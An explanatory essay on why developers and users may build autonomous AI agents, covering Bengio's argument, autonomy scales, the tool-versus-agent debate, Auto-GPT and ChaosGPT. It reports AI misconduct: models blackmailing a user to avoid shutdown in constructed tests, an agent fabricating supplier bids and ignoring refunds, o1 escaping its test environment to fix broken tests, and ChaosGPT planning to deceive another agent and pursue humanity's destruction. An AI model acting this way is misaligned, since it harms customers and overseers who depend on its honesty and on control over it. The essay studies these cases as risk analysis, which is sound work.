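# Why developers and users will build autonomous AI agents anyway: the argument, the evidence and Yoshua Bengio's calls for restriction

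## What autonomous agents are and what the argument claims

An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal without a human approving each one. If the owner of a small shop asks a chatbot how to raise sales, the chatbot suggests changes and the owner decides which to make. The owner could instead give an agent access to the shop's accounts, the power to set prices and write to suppliers, and the instruction to raise sales. The agent then looks up what competitors charge, changes the prices, orders stock, and adjusts after checking the next day's sales, and the owner may learn of these actions only later, from the bank statement.

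Some AI researchers argue that people will build and run such agents even when they know the agents are dangerous. The best known is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Bengio described how dangerous agents might come to exist, and he has pressed for limits on them since.

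The chatbot in the example is a tool AI, which answers questions or does a set task for a person and pursues no goals of its own. Turning a chatbot into an agent is a small step because both can run on the same language model. An agent wrapper, which is ordinary software, calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions it proposes and feeds back the results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that harm from a chatbot often comes through a user who acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly.

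The shop is a real case. In a 2025 experiment called *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small store in an Anthropic office for about a month. They instructed Claude to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers over the office chat system, change the checkout prices and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the fridge. Claude chose what to sell and at what price, and it lost money.

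The agent's *goal* was profit. When an employee asked for Dutch chocolate milk, the agent found a supplier. Finding one was a *subgoal*, a step toward profit. An *instrumental goal* is a subgoal that an agent adopts because it helps with its main goal. Researchers worry most about instrumental goals that would help with almost any main goal, such as gaining resources or staying switched on. A shop agent, for example, has to stay switched on to sell anything. Experiments give this worry some support. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown, though the researchers had constructed those scenarios.

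Instrumental goals matter most when the main goal is *open-ended*, meaning it has no natural stopping point or fixed list of permitted means. "Make money" is an open-ended goal, unlike a bounded task such as "fix this bug". In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and handed it to an agent called Luna. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the company told the agent to do whatever it wanted with the shop.

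*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what people want from an AI system and what the system in effect pursues. The office shop showed a mild form of it. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. Claude handed out discount codes, gave away a tungsten cube and kept a 25% staff discount even though nearly every customer was staff. It was arguably pursuing its customers' approval at the expense of profit. A later model, Claude Opus 5, erred in the opposite direction. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it reached a record average balance of $11,182 over a simulated year of running vending machines, but also fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. No real customer lost anything, and behaviour in a simulation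 may not carry over to a live business. Still, a shop owner who asks for profit usually also wants customers to get their refunds, and may not think to say so.

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. Anthropic suggested it as a possible remedy for the shop: reward sound business decisions and discourage selling heavy metals at a loss. Formally, the training adjusts the system to maximise the expected value of

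r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Much then depends on what r measures. If it is the daily change in the bank balance, a refund of $20 left unpaid adds as much to the score as $20 earned by careful buying. The method can therefore cure one misalignment and produce another.

### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers graded autonomy long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and to the car industry's levels of automated driving. Several rival scales now exist for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts them by whether they measure the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role toward the user, or the user's role toward the agent.

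*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, and others have since adopted them.

| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both do tasks | Edit the plan, take over the agent's work |
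| 3 | Consultant | The agent, asking for the user's preferences and expertise | Comment, pause the work, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent, turning to the user only when it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Approve or refuse, supply a password |
| 5 | Observer | The agent alone | Read the activity log, use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues imagine the same model with the same tools at each level, to show that the levels do not depend on how good the agent is. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. As an operator, the user does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked. As a consultant, the user reviews the agent's plan, objects that the statistics should wait until the research questions are settled, and receives a new plan. As an observer, the user gets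 a finished report with figures, without being asked anything along the way.

They conclude from this that autonomy is a design decision. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and distinguish it from capability, which is how well the agent performs on tests. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in their usage increases with the tools an agent can use. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day unsupervised, has low agency but high autonomy.

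The second phase of Anthropic's office shop shows that an agent can become more capable without being given more permission. In *Project Vend* (December 2025), the company moved to newer models and gave the agent a web browser and a customer database. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Yet Anthropic still withheld a payment interface, so that the agent would always check with a human before buying anything. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues more generally that the autonomy an organisation allows should depend on the accountability it is willing to assume. Reversibility also matters, because a command to a chemical plant may be impossible to undo, unlike a change to a code repository.

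A single product can operate at several levels. Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to 30 agents on the market and found that ordinary chat sits at level 1, while a "deep research" mode in the same product can run at levels 3 to 5. Luna's shop seems to belong around level 4. Andon Market's web page *On Running a Real Business*, written in the agent's voice, describes dozens of daily decisions, most made without human input, and questions to a "Board" when something blocks the work. This is the shop's own account and would need to be checked against the logs.

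Bengio uses the words differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on how goal-directed a system is, how many actions it can take and how intelligent it is. By that definition, a smarter model has more agency even if its permissions stay the same. Under either usage, developers still have a choice, because they can narrow a system's knowledge, limit its actions or shorten its planning horizon. Feng and colleagues show that someone decides how much autonomy an agent gets. Bengio's argument is about how those people will decide, given what they stand to gain.

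### The argument in five premises

Bengio does not number his steps in this way, but his 2023 essay and the 2025 paper together support the following reconstruction.

1. People can build capable autonomous agents.
2. Autonomy brings an advantage to whoever deploys it.
3. Some people will set open-ended or harmful goals on purpose.
4. Knowledge of the danger will not stop all of them.
5. So restraint needs rules that bind everyone.

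The first four premises are empirical, and evidence could count against each. Premises 2 and 3 describe separate motives, since a company may build a dangerous agent purely for profit and a person may build one purely out of ill will.

**Premise 1** would be doubtful if agents kept failing at long tasks however much the models and their tools improved. Agents have failed often in the shop experiments. The programmer Willison (2026) relayed a report that Andon Labs' agent ordered 120 eggs for a Stockholm café with no stove and, when staff objected, suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. After the second phase of its own shop, Anthropic wrote that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide. But that shop went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within the year, and single blunders are weak evidence against a premise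 about what people *can* build. Agents' lack of a body has also been a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Fortune (2026) reported that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers.

**Premise 2** is more open to dispute. Bengio argues that companies fighting for market share, or armed forces preparing for cyberwar, may find that more autonomy makes their systems stronger. Feng and colleagues deny that more autonomy necessarily makes an agent better. Small errors compound when nobody intervenes, and they think the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions, for instance where the material is so complex that a human would only add mistakes. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise cites the view that semi-autonomous arrangements offer a better balance of risk and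 benefit. If deployers come to agree, competition might push agents only as far as level 3 or 4. But the premise is about advantage *to whoever deploys the agent*, and an arrangement that is bad for society can still be good for a firm that keeps the profits while others bear part of the risk. Evidence against the premise would therefore have to show that firms and armed forces do better on their own terms when they keep a human involved.

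Luna's instructions are already strong evidence for the open-ended half of **premise 3**, and Staufer and colleagues include an agent in their index only if it can pursue high-level objectives such as "make money". The harmful half concerns the rare people who would give an agent a destructive goal. Bengio thinks that one or a few of them would be enough once the recipe for a dangerous system is known and accessible, and he expects developers to let users state goals in ordinary language, which would let almost anyone give an agent a nefarious goal. Auto-GPT, a 2023 agent wrapper, gave an early chance to see what users would ask for. The premise would be weaker if agents were widely available for years and nobody tried anything destructive. Safeguards that reliably refused harmful requests would also weaken it, although they would block such people without showing that they do not exist.

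Bengio and colleagues support **premise 4** with psychology and incentives. They argue that people tend to believe what suits their interests, that some will understand the risk and still judge it worth taking, and that a few would be content to see machines replace humanity. Evidence against the premise would be a developer or an army that learns of a danger and gives up a real advantage when no rule requires it, though one such case would not refute a premise about *all* of them. How much the word "all" matters depends on how many can build the system. Three decisions to stop would be enough if only three companies could build it, but a thousand would not be enough if any competent programmer could.

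**Premise 5**, the conclusion, is only partly empirical. It includes a judgement that the harm would be bad enough to justify restricting everyone, including people who would have used agents well. It also depends on rules restraining people who are not deterred by knowing the risks. Bengio and colleagues argue from game theory that global coordination is the only solution when each competitor gains by pressing ahead but everyone may lose in the end. A critic can accept the first four premises and still reject this one, arguing that nobody could enforce such rules or that defences against dangerous agents would cost less.

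### Will people build them, and will it end badly?

Discussions of the argument often conflate three claims: that people will build autonomous agents, that they will build superintelligent agents, and that those agents will be catastrophic. The quality of the evidence differs greatly between them.

Companies already sell autonomous agents, so the prediction that people would build them has come true. It is still unclear how much autonomy people will give them and for what purposes.

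Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and Bengio has to argue from principle that it is possible. He reasons that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle learn as well as a human does. It would then have advantages that no brain has, such as copying itself onto many machines and pooling what the copies learn. Reinforcement learning already produces systems directed toward goals. He concludes that a superintelligent agent could be built once the principles are known, but concedes that this does not mean one will be built. The argument depends on premises 2 to 4 for that further claim, and evidence from shopkeeping agents supports the claim only indirectly.

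The claim of catastrophe needs further premises about misalignment and about what a misaligned system could do. Bengio uses the term *rogue AI* for an autonomous system that *could* act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large share of humanity, and he says explicitly that his argument does not settle whether such a system would. The 2025 paper treats the severity as extreme and the likelihood as unknown. We can ask whether people will build agents, including superintelligent ones, without settling that likelihood. For example, someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred may accept all five premises and want binding rules. Someone who thinks disaster is certain once such agents exist may still doubt premise 2 and expect that nobody will find them worth building.

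## 2012 to 2022: would useful AI be a tool or an agent?

Researchers were arguing about whether autonomy brings an advantage a decade before Bengio's essay. The argument took shape when Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, which evaluates charities, would not recommend the Institute. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell about it. The Institute was a small organisation that feared a very capable AI would reshape the world to suit its own goals, and it wanted to work out in advance how to give such an AI goals that humans could live with. One of Karnofsky's objections was that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI.

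Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, took Google Maps as his model. It plans routes far better than he could, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. If he dislikes the route, he changes the settings or ignores it. He then described tools and agents as programs that share their first step. Given a fixed set of data D and a quantity P to be made as large as possible, both compute

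a* = the action a with the highest P(a, D)

A tool then displays a*, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries out a*. A programmer who can write the first step separately can leave out the instruction to execute. Karnofsky thought this would hold even for a machine vastly more intelligent than people. He also thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could run as one.

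He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. He did not deny this, but argued that a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent would be unlikely to slow down to apply the Institute's safety theory. He concluded that the remedy would have to be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. Bengio later drew a similar conclusion from his own argument about competition.

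Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, replied the same year. Most of his reply concerned safety. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but the user would have to trust a prediction that no human could check. Yudkowsky also argued that "display the result" is not a simple instruction, using an example from a commenter. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease most cheaply, and the tool, built to make predictions that come true, answers that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

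Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with. In most other cases, he argued, human advice takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. This is a fair correction, but a fuel controller has one narrow job. It shows that engineers readily remove the human from a decision, but it doesn't show that they will give a machine an open-ended goal.

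*Tools want to become agents* offers a different reason to doubt that tools would stay tools. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources its controller has, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI act. The tool would have followed its instructions exactly, and the user would have a good reason to turn it into an agent.

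### Gwern's two arguments

The fullest case against tool AIs is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen first published in 2016 and has revised since. It makes two independent arguments. The economic argument is that an agent that acts directly will outcompete a tool that waits for a human. The argument about intelligence is that a system will learn better if it can choose its own data, experiments and computation.

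Trading illustrates the economic argument. Suppose a share's price on one exchange lags its price on another for five milliseconds. A program needs one millisecond to spot the gap and prepare an order. If a trader has to approve the order and takes two seconds to read it and click, the approval alone takes 400 times as long as the gap lasts. These numbers are invented, but the trader would be too slow with any plausible numbers.

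A better program would not help either. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if one step takes up a share h of the total time, then improving all the other steps can never make the process more than 1/h times as fast. Gwern supposes that the human accounts for half the delay, so that even a perfect program could only double the speed. Removing the human, by contrast, makes the process faster by a factor of

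1 + (human time ÷ machine time)

If the program and the trader each need two seconds, removing the trader makes the process twice as fast. If the program needs only one millisecond, removing the trader makes it 2,001 times as fast. The incentive to remove the human grows as the machine improves, and Gwern argues that at some point a firm may accept an AI that is worse in several other ways because it is so much faster. A firm that removes the human also gives up the chance to intervene. Gwern's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted before its staff could work out what had gone wrong.

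Agents have advantages besides speed. In "advanced chess", where players may consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, on Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and the human role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. A person who only approves a machine's suggestions also loses practice and becomes worse at checking them. Customers, too, usually want the result. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive and would be happy not to drive. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters may delay agents, but expects the pressure to build them to persist.

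This argument is strong where a decision cannot wait, but it applies less to open-ended goals. The trading firm can decide in advance which shares the program may trade, how much it may hold and the loss at which it must stop. The program is autonomous because nobody approves the individual trades, but a human has still set its limits.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that agents would be better than tools even at answering questions. He begins with a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, in which case it is a tool. To show that agents would be better, he goes through the choices a learning system can make: which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute before answering, which examples to train on, how to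 design the next system, and what to try in the outside world.

Choosing one's own data can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees above which a component fails. If the engineer picks temperatures at random, it would take roughly a thousand tests to be likely to get that close. But if the engineer tests 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, each test halves the range, and ten are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples with random sampling, but only on the order of log(1/ε) with chosen sampling. Gwern cites this result for a toy problem, and the savings in practice can be much smaller.

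His best example involving action is the Go program AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, as a tool would. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. Similarly, a large set of random robot arm movements may not include a single successful grip, which would leave a system that only studies the recordings with no example to learn from. A system that can try a movement, see what happens and adjust will eventually learn to grip.

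Most of these examples, however, involve very little of what people fear in an agent. A program that picks its next training image and a network that gives more weight to one part of a sentence both make choices, but neither needs a goal in the world or any power over it. Even AlphaGo's experiments took place on a Go board. Gwern answers that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its surroundings, and that the more layers a system can model and control, the more it can do. This is plausible, and the argument depends on it, because the risk comes mainly from the outermost layer, where the system spends money and deals with people.

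In 2020 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model that was far more versatile than earlier systems, though it learned from a fixed body of text without choosing any of it or acting on anything. That counts against the claim that intelligence requires agency. But in a later revision Gwern remarks how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after only this kind of training. A system can evidently learn a great deal as a tool and then be quite easy to use as an agent, so the case for expecting agents rests mainly on the economic argument.

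### Drexler's alternative: many bounded services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also doubted the economic argument, at least for the agents that worried people most. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that advanced AI would arrive as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems, each built for a task, which together could do anything a single general agent could. Some of these systems would develop new services, so if a customer needed something that no existing system provided, they would design, test and deliver it.

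He argues that great knowledge does not by itself produce ambitions, and his simplest example is translation. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job would still be to turn one text into another and then stop. Engineers who optimised it for quality and low cost would also remove any activity unrelated to translation.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to much larger jobs. He argues that it would not be sensible to organise medical research as one task for one machine. Critics had imagined a superintelligent agent that is told to cure cancer and steals resources or kidnaps people for experiments. In Drexler's alternative, some systems would model cells, others would plan experiments, and others would compare competing proposals or look for faults in them. Hospitals, regulators and funders would make the decisions that the law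 already requires them to make. He treats human oversight as part of the service, because the purpose of the work is to get people what they want.

Drexler concedes Gwern's point about speed, and expects competition to lead people to hand decisions to machines in missile defence and financial trading. But he distinguishes these tactical decisions from strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and there is more time. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could quickly pick one. And a strategy developed slowly can provide for very fast action. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to develop and includes a prompt counterstrike. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority and lose little by doing so.

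The disagreement between Drexler and Gwern is narrower than the titles of their works suggest. Drexler's services include agents, as long as they are stable and have bounded tasks, and Gwern's trading program could be one of them. They disagree about whether a customer gains anything more by handing over the whole goal. Gwern thinks each remaining human decision is a bottleneck that competitors will remove. Drexler thinks the decisions at the top are few and slow enough that leaving them to humans loses almost nothing.

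One could settle this by giving the same long job, such as running a business for a year, to a set of bounded services under a human manager and to a single agent told only to make a profit. The comparison would have to count the manager's wages and the agent's mistakes. Drexler would be right about the incentives if the managed services did about as well, and Gwern would be right if the agent did better and its lead grew as the models improved. It would also matter where the manager's delays arose, because waiting a day for approval of a new product line may be harmless, but waiting a day to answer each supplier could lose the business. Later sales of agents test part of this, since they show whether customers choose to delegate when both kinds of product are available.

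Even if Drexler is right that AI services can provide the value people want from general agents, people may still build the riskier agents, as he acknowledges. The services that make general agents unnecessary would also make them easier to build, and because many people want to achieve that old ambition, he thinks such agents are likely to appear "unless actively prevented". He considers systems that pursue open-ended goals in the world, such as "money-maximizers", an especially difficult problem. Society may get all the translation and medical research it needs from bounded services, but a person who simply wants more money has a reason to give an AI that open-ended goal.

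### Carlsmith puts a number on it

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stated the disputed claim as an explicit premise and gave it a probability. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business and military strategy. *Agentic planning* means that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

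A system can have all three properties without having an open-ended goal. A superhuman engineering agent with a fixed assignment could qualify if it planned its own work and understood what it could do with control over budgets and people. Some of the bounded agents in Drexler's scheme might therefore meet Carlsmith's definition, and someone could agree with Drexler about services and still accept much of Carlsmith's premise.

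Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strong incentives to build these systems. The most obvious is that they would be useful, since many valuable tasks require a system to pursue an objective as circumstances change and to understand how people will respond. The second is that the most efficient way to get a very capable system may be to train a general planner with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to particular jobs, even if a narrower system would have been enough. The third is that planning and awareness might emerge as a by-product of training for sophisticated performance, even if no developer intended them.

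*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the website of a later book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, makes similar claims with examples from after Carlsmith's report. It argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective, and cites a test in which OpenAI's model o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The episode is suggestive, but OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to solve hard problems, so it is weak evidence that agency emerges when developers don't reward persistence. The page also says that developers are deliberately making AI agentic because their users want it. If so, the forecast depends less on agency emerging as a by-product of training, because the developers' intentions would be enough to produce it.

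Carlsmith put the probability of strong incentives to build such systems at 80%, on the condition that building them becomes possible and financially feasible by 2070. He gave that condition a probability of 65%, so the probability of both is 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%. These figures are his considered judgements and don't come from a data set. His argument for catastrophe needed four further premises about how hard such systems are to control and what would follow if control failed.

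The remaining 20% came mainly from the possibility that planning combined with strategic awareness would prove less useful, or less necessary, than it seems. Carlsmith was wary of his own intuitions about what a task requires. Perhaps collections of specialised systems could perform most tasks without together forming a system that plans and is strategically aware, much as Drexler had proposed, or perhaps single neural networks could do so without planning in the relevant sense. He expected simpler systems to remain important to the economy in any case, but the premise would fail only if they were nearly the only kind worth building.

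## Spring 2023: Auto-GPT and people who set dangerous goals on purpose

Carlsmith had to estimate how strongly people would want agents that plan, but a year later anyone could see what the public did with one. On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a software company in Edinburgh, posted a free program called Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, could only produce text, and Auto-GPT was an agent wrapper that turned that text into actions. Users needed a paid OpenAI account and some patience to install the software, and then they gave it a goal.

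### How the wrapper worked

The user gave the agent a name, a role and one or more goals in ordinary English. Auto-GPT added standing instructions, which a programmer reverse-engineered and posted on OpenAI's forum as *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. They required the model to make every decision without asking the user for help, and to prefer simple strategies with "no legal complications". They also listed a short-term memory limit of about 4,000 words, so the model was to save anything important to a file immediately.

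After that the program ran in a loop. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tried it in a simulated web shop, with goals such as buying a folding faux-leather storage box measuring 60 by 40 by 40 cm. One pass through the loop goes roughly like this:

1. Goal: the wrapper sends the model the goal, the standing instructions and a list of commands it may use, such as searching the shop or clicking on an item.
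2. Plan: the model writes down its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan, and then names one command, perhaps a search for "faux leather folding storage box".
3. Action: the wrapper picks the command out of the text and runs the search.
4. Result: the wrapper adds the list of boxes it found to the text.
5. New plan: the wrapper sends everything back with a stock message, in the place where a human would have typed the next question. The model revises its plan and names the next command.

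In the shop test, this loop continued until the agent bought something or ran out of steps. The model itself never changed. On each pass, the wrapper prompted it only for the next action and repeated the goal, which kept it on task.

By default, Auto-GPT also stopped after each pass until the user approved the next action by typing "y", so it was not yet an autonomous agent. But the user could approve a batch of actions in advance, or start the program in "continuous mode", which required no approval. On the *Auto-GPT* page of PyPI, a public index of software, the developers advised against continuous mode, warning that the agent might run forever or do things its user would never have authorised. Karnofsky had pointed out that a programmer can leave out the instruction to execute. Auto-GPT's programmers included that instruction but made it wait for a human's approval, and any user could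 remove this requirement by adding one word to the command that started the program.

Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, describes the origin of a second wrapper, BabyAGI. Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle investor who did not consider himself a software developer, saw people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the entire company. His first version did not act on its own answers, but within weeks other developers had written versions that did.

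### Fast spread, poor results

GitHub users can star a project, much as they would bookmark a page. Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023) listed Auto-GPT with 2,104 stars on 2 April, 1,509 of them new. By 21 April it had more than 100,000, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, which put it ahead of established projects such as the Go programming language. Star History, which tracks these counts, gives 187,900 at the start of November 2026, so more than half of the stars came in the first 22 days. Starring a project takes one click and is evidence of curiosity rather than use. But some people did use these programs, and Kahn mentions agents that looked for sales prospects, researched products, prepared podcasts, and wrote and tested software.

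The agents were not very good at any of this. With GPT-4, Auto-GPT completed 24% of the 50 shopping tasks that Yang and colleagues set it, about the same as the 22.7% completed by a much smaller model trained specifically for the shop. Worse, it often bought the wrong item: it made a purchase in 68% of its attempts, and only about a third of those purchases matched the request. Auto-GPT did better in a text-based simulation of household chores, where it completed 48.5% of 134 tasks with GPT-4 but only 7.5% with the older GPT-3.5.

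A harder test, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), came in November. Its 466 questions are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding on a US government website how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial. People answered 92% of them correctly. Results listed in *Eliza* (2025) show that Auto-GPT added little to GPT-4 at the time. On the easiest questions, GPT-4 alone got 9.7% and Auto-GPT 15.1%. On the middle level, GPT-4 got 1.9% and Auto-GPT 0.6%, and neither answered any of the hardest questions correctly. Auto-GPT may have done worse on longer tasks because it built each step on the last, including any mistakes, but a gap of about one percentage point is too small to prove this.

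Auto-GPT's developers called it an experiment, warned that it was expensive to run, and asked anyone who found that it worked well in a complex business to let them know. Weng (2023), in an overview of how such agents work, also called it a proof-of-concept demo. The blogger thezvi, in *On AutoGPT*, expected large jumps in ability as people improved the various parts, and large jumps did follow. By 2025, according to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions. The comparison is loose because the questions and the wrapper were different. But another model, GPT-4.1, scored almost the same in two different wrappers (49.7% and 50.3%), which suggests that much of the improvement came from better models. The method for building an agent was therefore already public in 2023, but the models were not yet good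 enough.

### ChaosGPT

About a week after Auto-GPT's release, a user gave it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and told it to destroy humanity. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* lists the agent's other goals as world domination, chaos, the manipulation of humanity, and immortality. The user switched on continuous mode and posted a video of the run.

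ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapon available. It found the Tsar Bomba, the hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and concluded that it would need more power to get one. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, it then started a second AI agent to help with research. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and tell it to ignore its programming, but this did not work, so ChaosGPT went back to Google. When Vice wrote about the project, ChaosGPT had posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

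The Decoder notes that the agent in the video aimed to manipulate people only by lawful means, probably because Auto-GPT added a standing instruction to avoid legal complications to the user's order to exterminate everyone. An agent can evidently pursue a murderous goal while trying to stay within the law, but this restraint is unreliable because the user could have deleted the instruction.

Bengio drew two lessons from these programs. The first is that a user can supply a goal in one sentence. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is a dialogue with an imagined sceptic, who asks why anyone in their right mind would tell a computer to destroy humanity. Bengio answers with the history of genocide and war, and with ChaosGPT, which he calls a joke for now. He asks what the same instruction might lead to in five or ten years.

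His second lesson, about tool AI, is that a recipe for safe AI would not be enough, because society would also have to stop people from departing from it. He is "quite confident" that people could build superhuman oracles that would be safe because they would have no goals and no drive for self-preservation. But somebody could then write a wrapper that repeatedly asks the oracle how to achieve a goal. Auto-GPT did this with OpenAI's models, and he thinks it was harmless only because those models were not smarter than people.

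ChaosGPT is good evidence that setting a destructive goal is easy, but poor evidence of how many people would mean it, since its user may have wanted an audience. A capable agent would act on the instruction even if the user was joking. But most people who would set such a goal as a joke presumably wouldn't if they thought it might work.

### Who would do it on purpose?

Bengio's main candidates for setting dangerous goals on purpose are people who want to kill because of sociopathy, psychotic episodes, anger at injustice, or hatred fed by racism, conspiracy theories or cults. Such people already commit violence, but they are fairly rare and seldom have the means to kill on a vast scale. A nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, and it destroys one city. If the recipe for a rogue AI were public and the hardware cheap, these people would have the means. Bengio doubts that safeguards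 built into the models would stop them, because users found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months, and anyone running an open-source model can write its standing instructions.

Other people would build a dangerous agent because they misjudge the danger. The sceptic in the FAQ says that if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it. Bengio replies that people may be greedy or hold very false beliefs, may fail to notice the danger, or may notice it and take an excessive risk. His example is the first atomic test, in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the last of these best, since the physicists knew of the risk and chose to take it.

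Bengio also worries about researchers who are drawn to building human-like machines, with emotions, a human appearance or even consciousness. They mean no harm, and may feel something like a parent's affection for what they make. But a machine modeled on humans might share our instinct to survive. Evolution could safely give every animal that instinct because no single animal had massive destructive power. A superintelligent machine might have such power, and it could then treat anyone who tried to switch it off as a threat.

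The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues mentions people who would welcome the replacement of humanity by AI, but the essay and the FAQ do not. These people are a particular problem for the hope that knowledge will bring restraint, because evidence that an agent might displace humans would not deter them. They also need not hate anyone, so a search for signs of violence could miss them.

All four kinds of people deliberately build or run an autonomous agent, but only some of them intend the catastrophe. Bengio treats the two cases separately in his formula.

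### The formula in the FAQ

Bengio invites experts to put probabilities on four statements and combine them. All four assume that society makes no relevant change to its rules.

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will intentionally tell such a system to achieve something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
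- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

The middle factor is the probability that at least one of B and C happens, which is 1 minus the probability that neither happens. The last factor is the probability that the defences fail.

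If the four probabilities were 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 (illustrative numbers, not Bengio's), the chance that neither B nor C happens would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of at least one would be 0.6. The defences would fail with probability 0.4, and the risk would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%.

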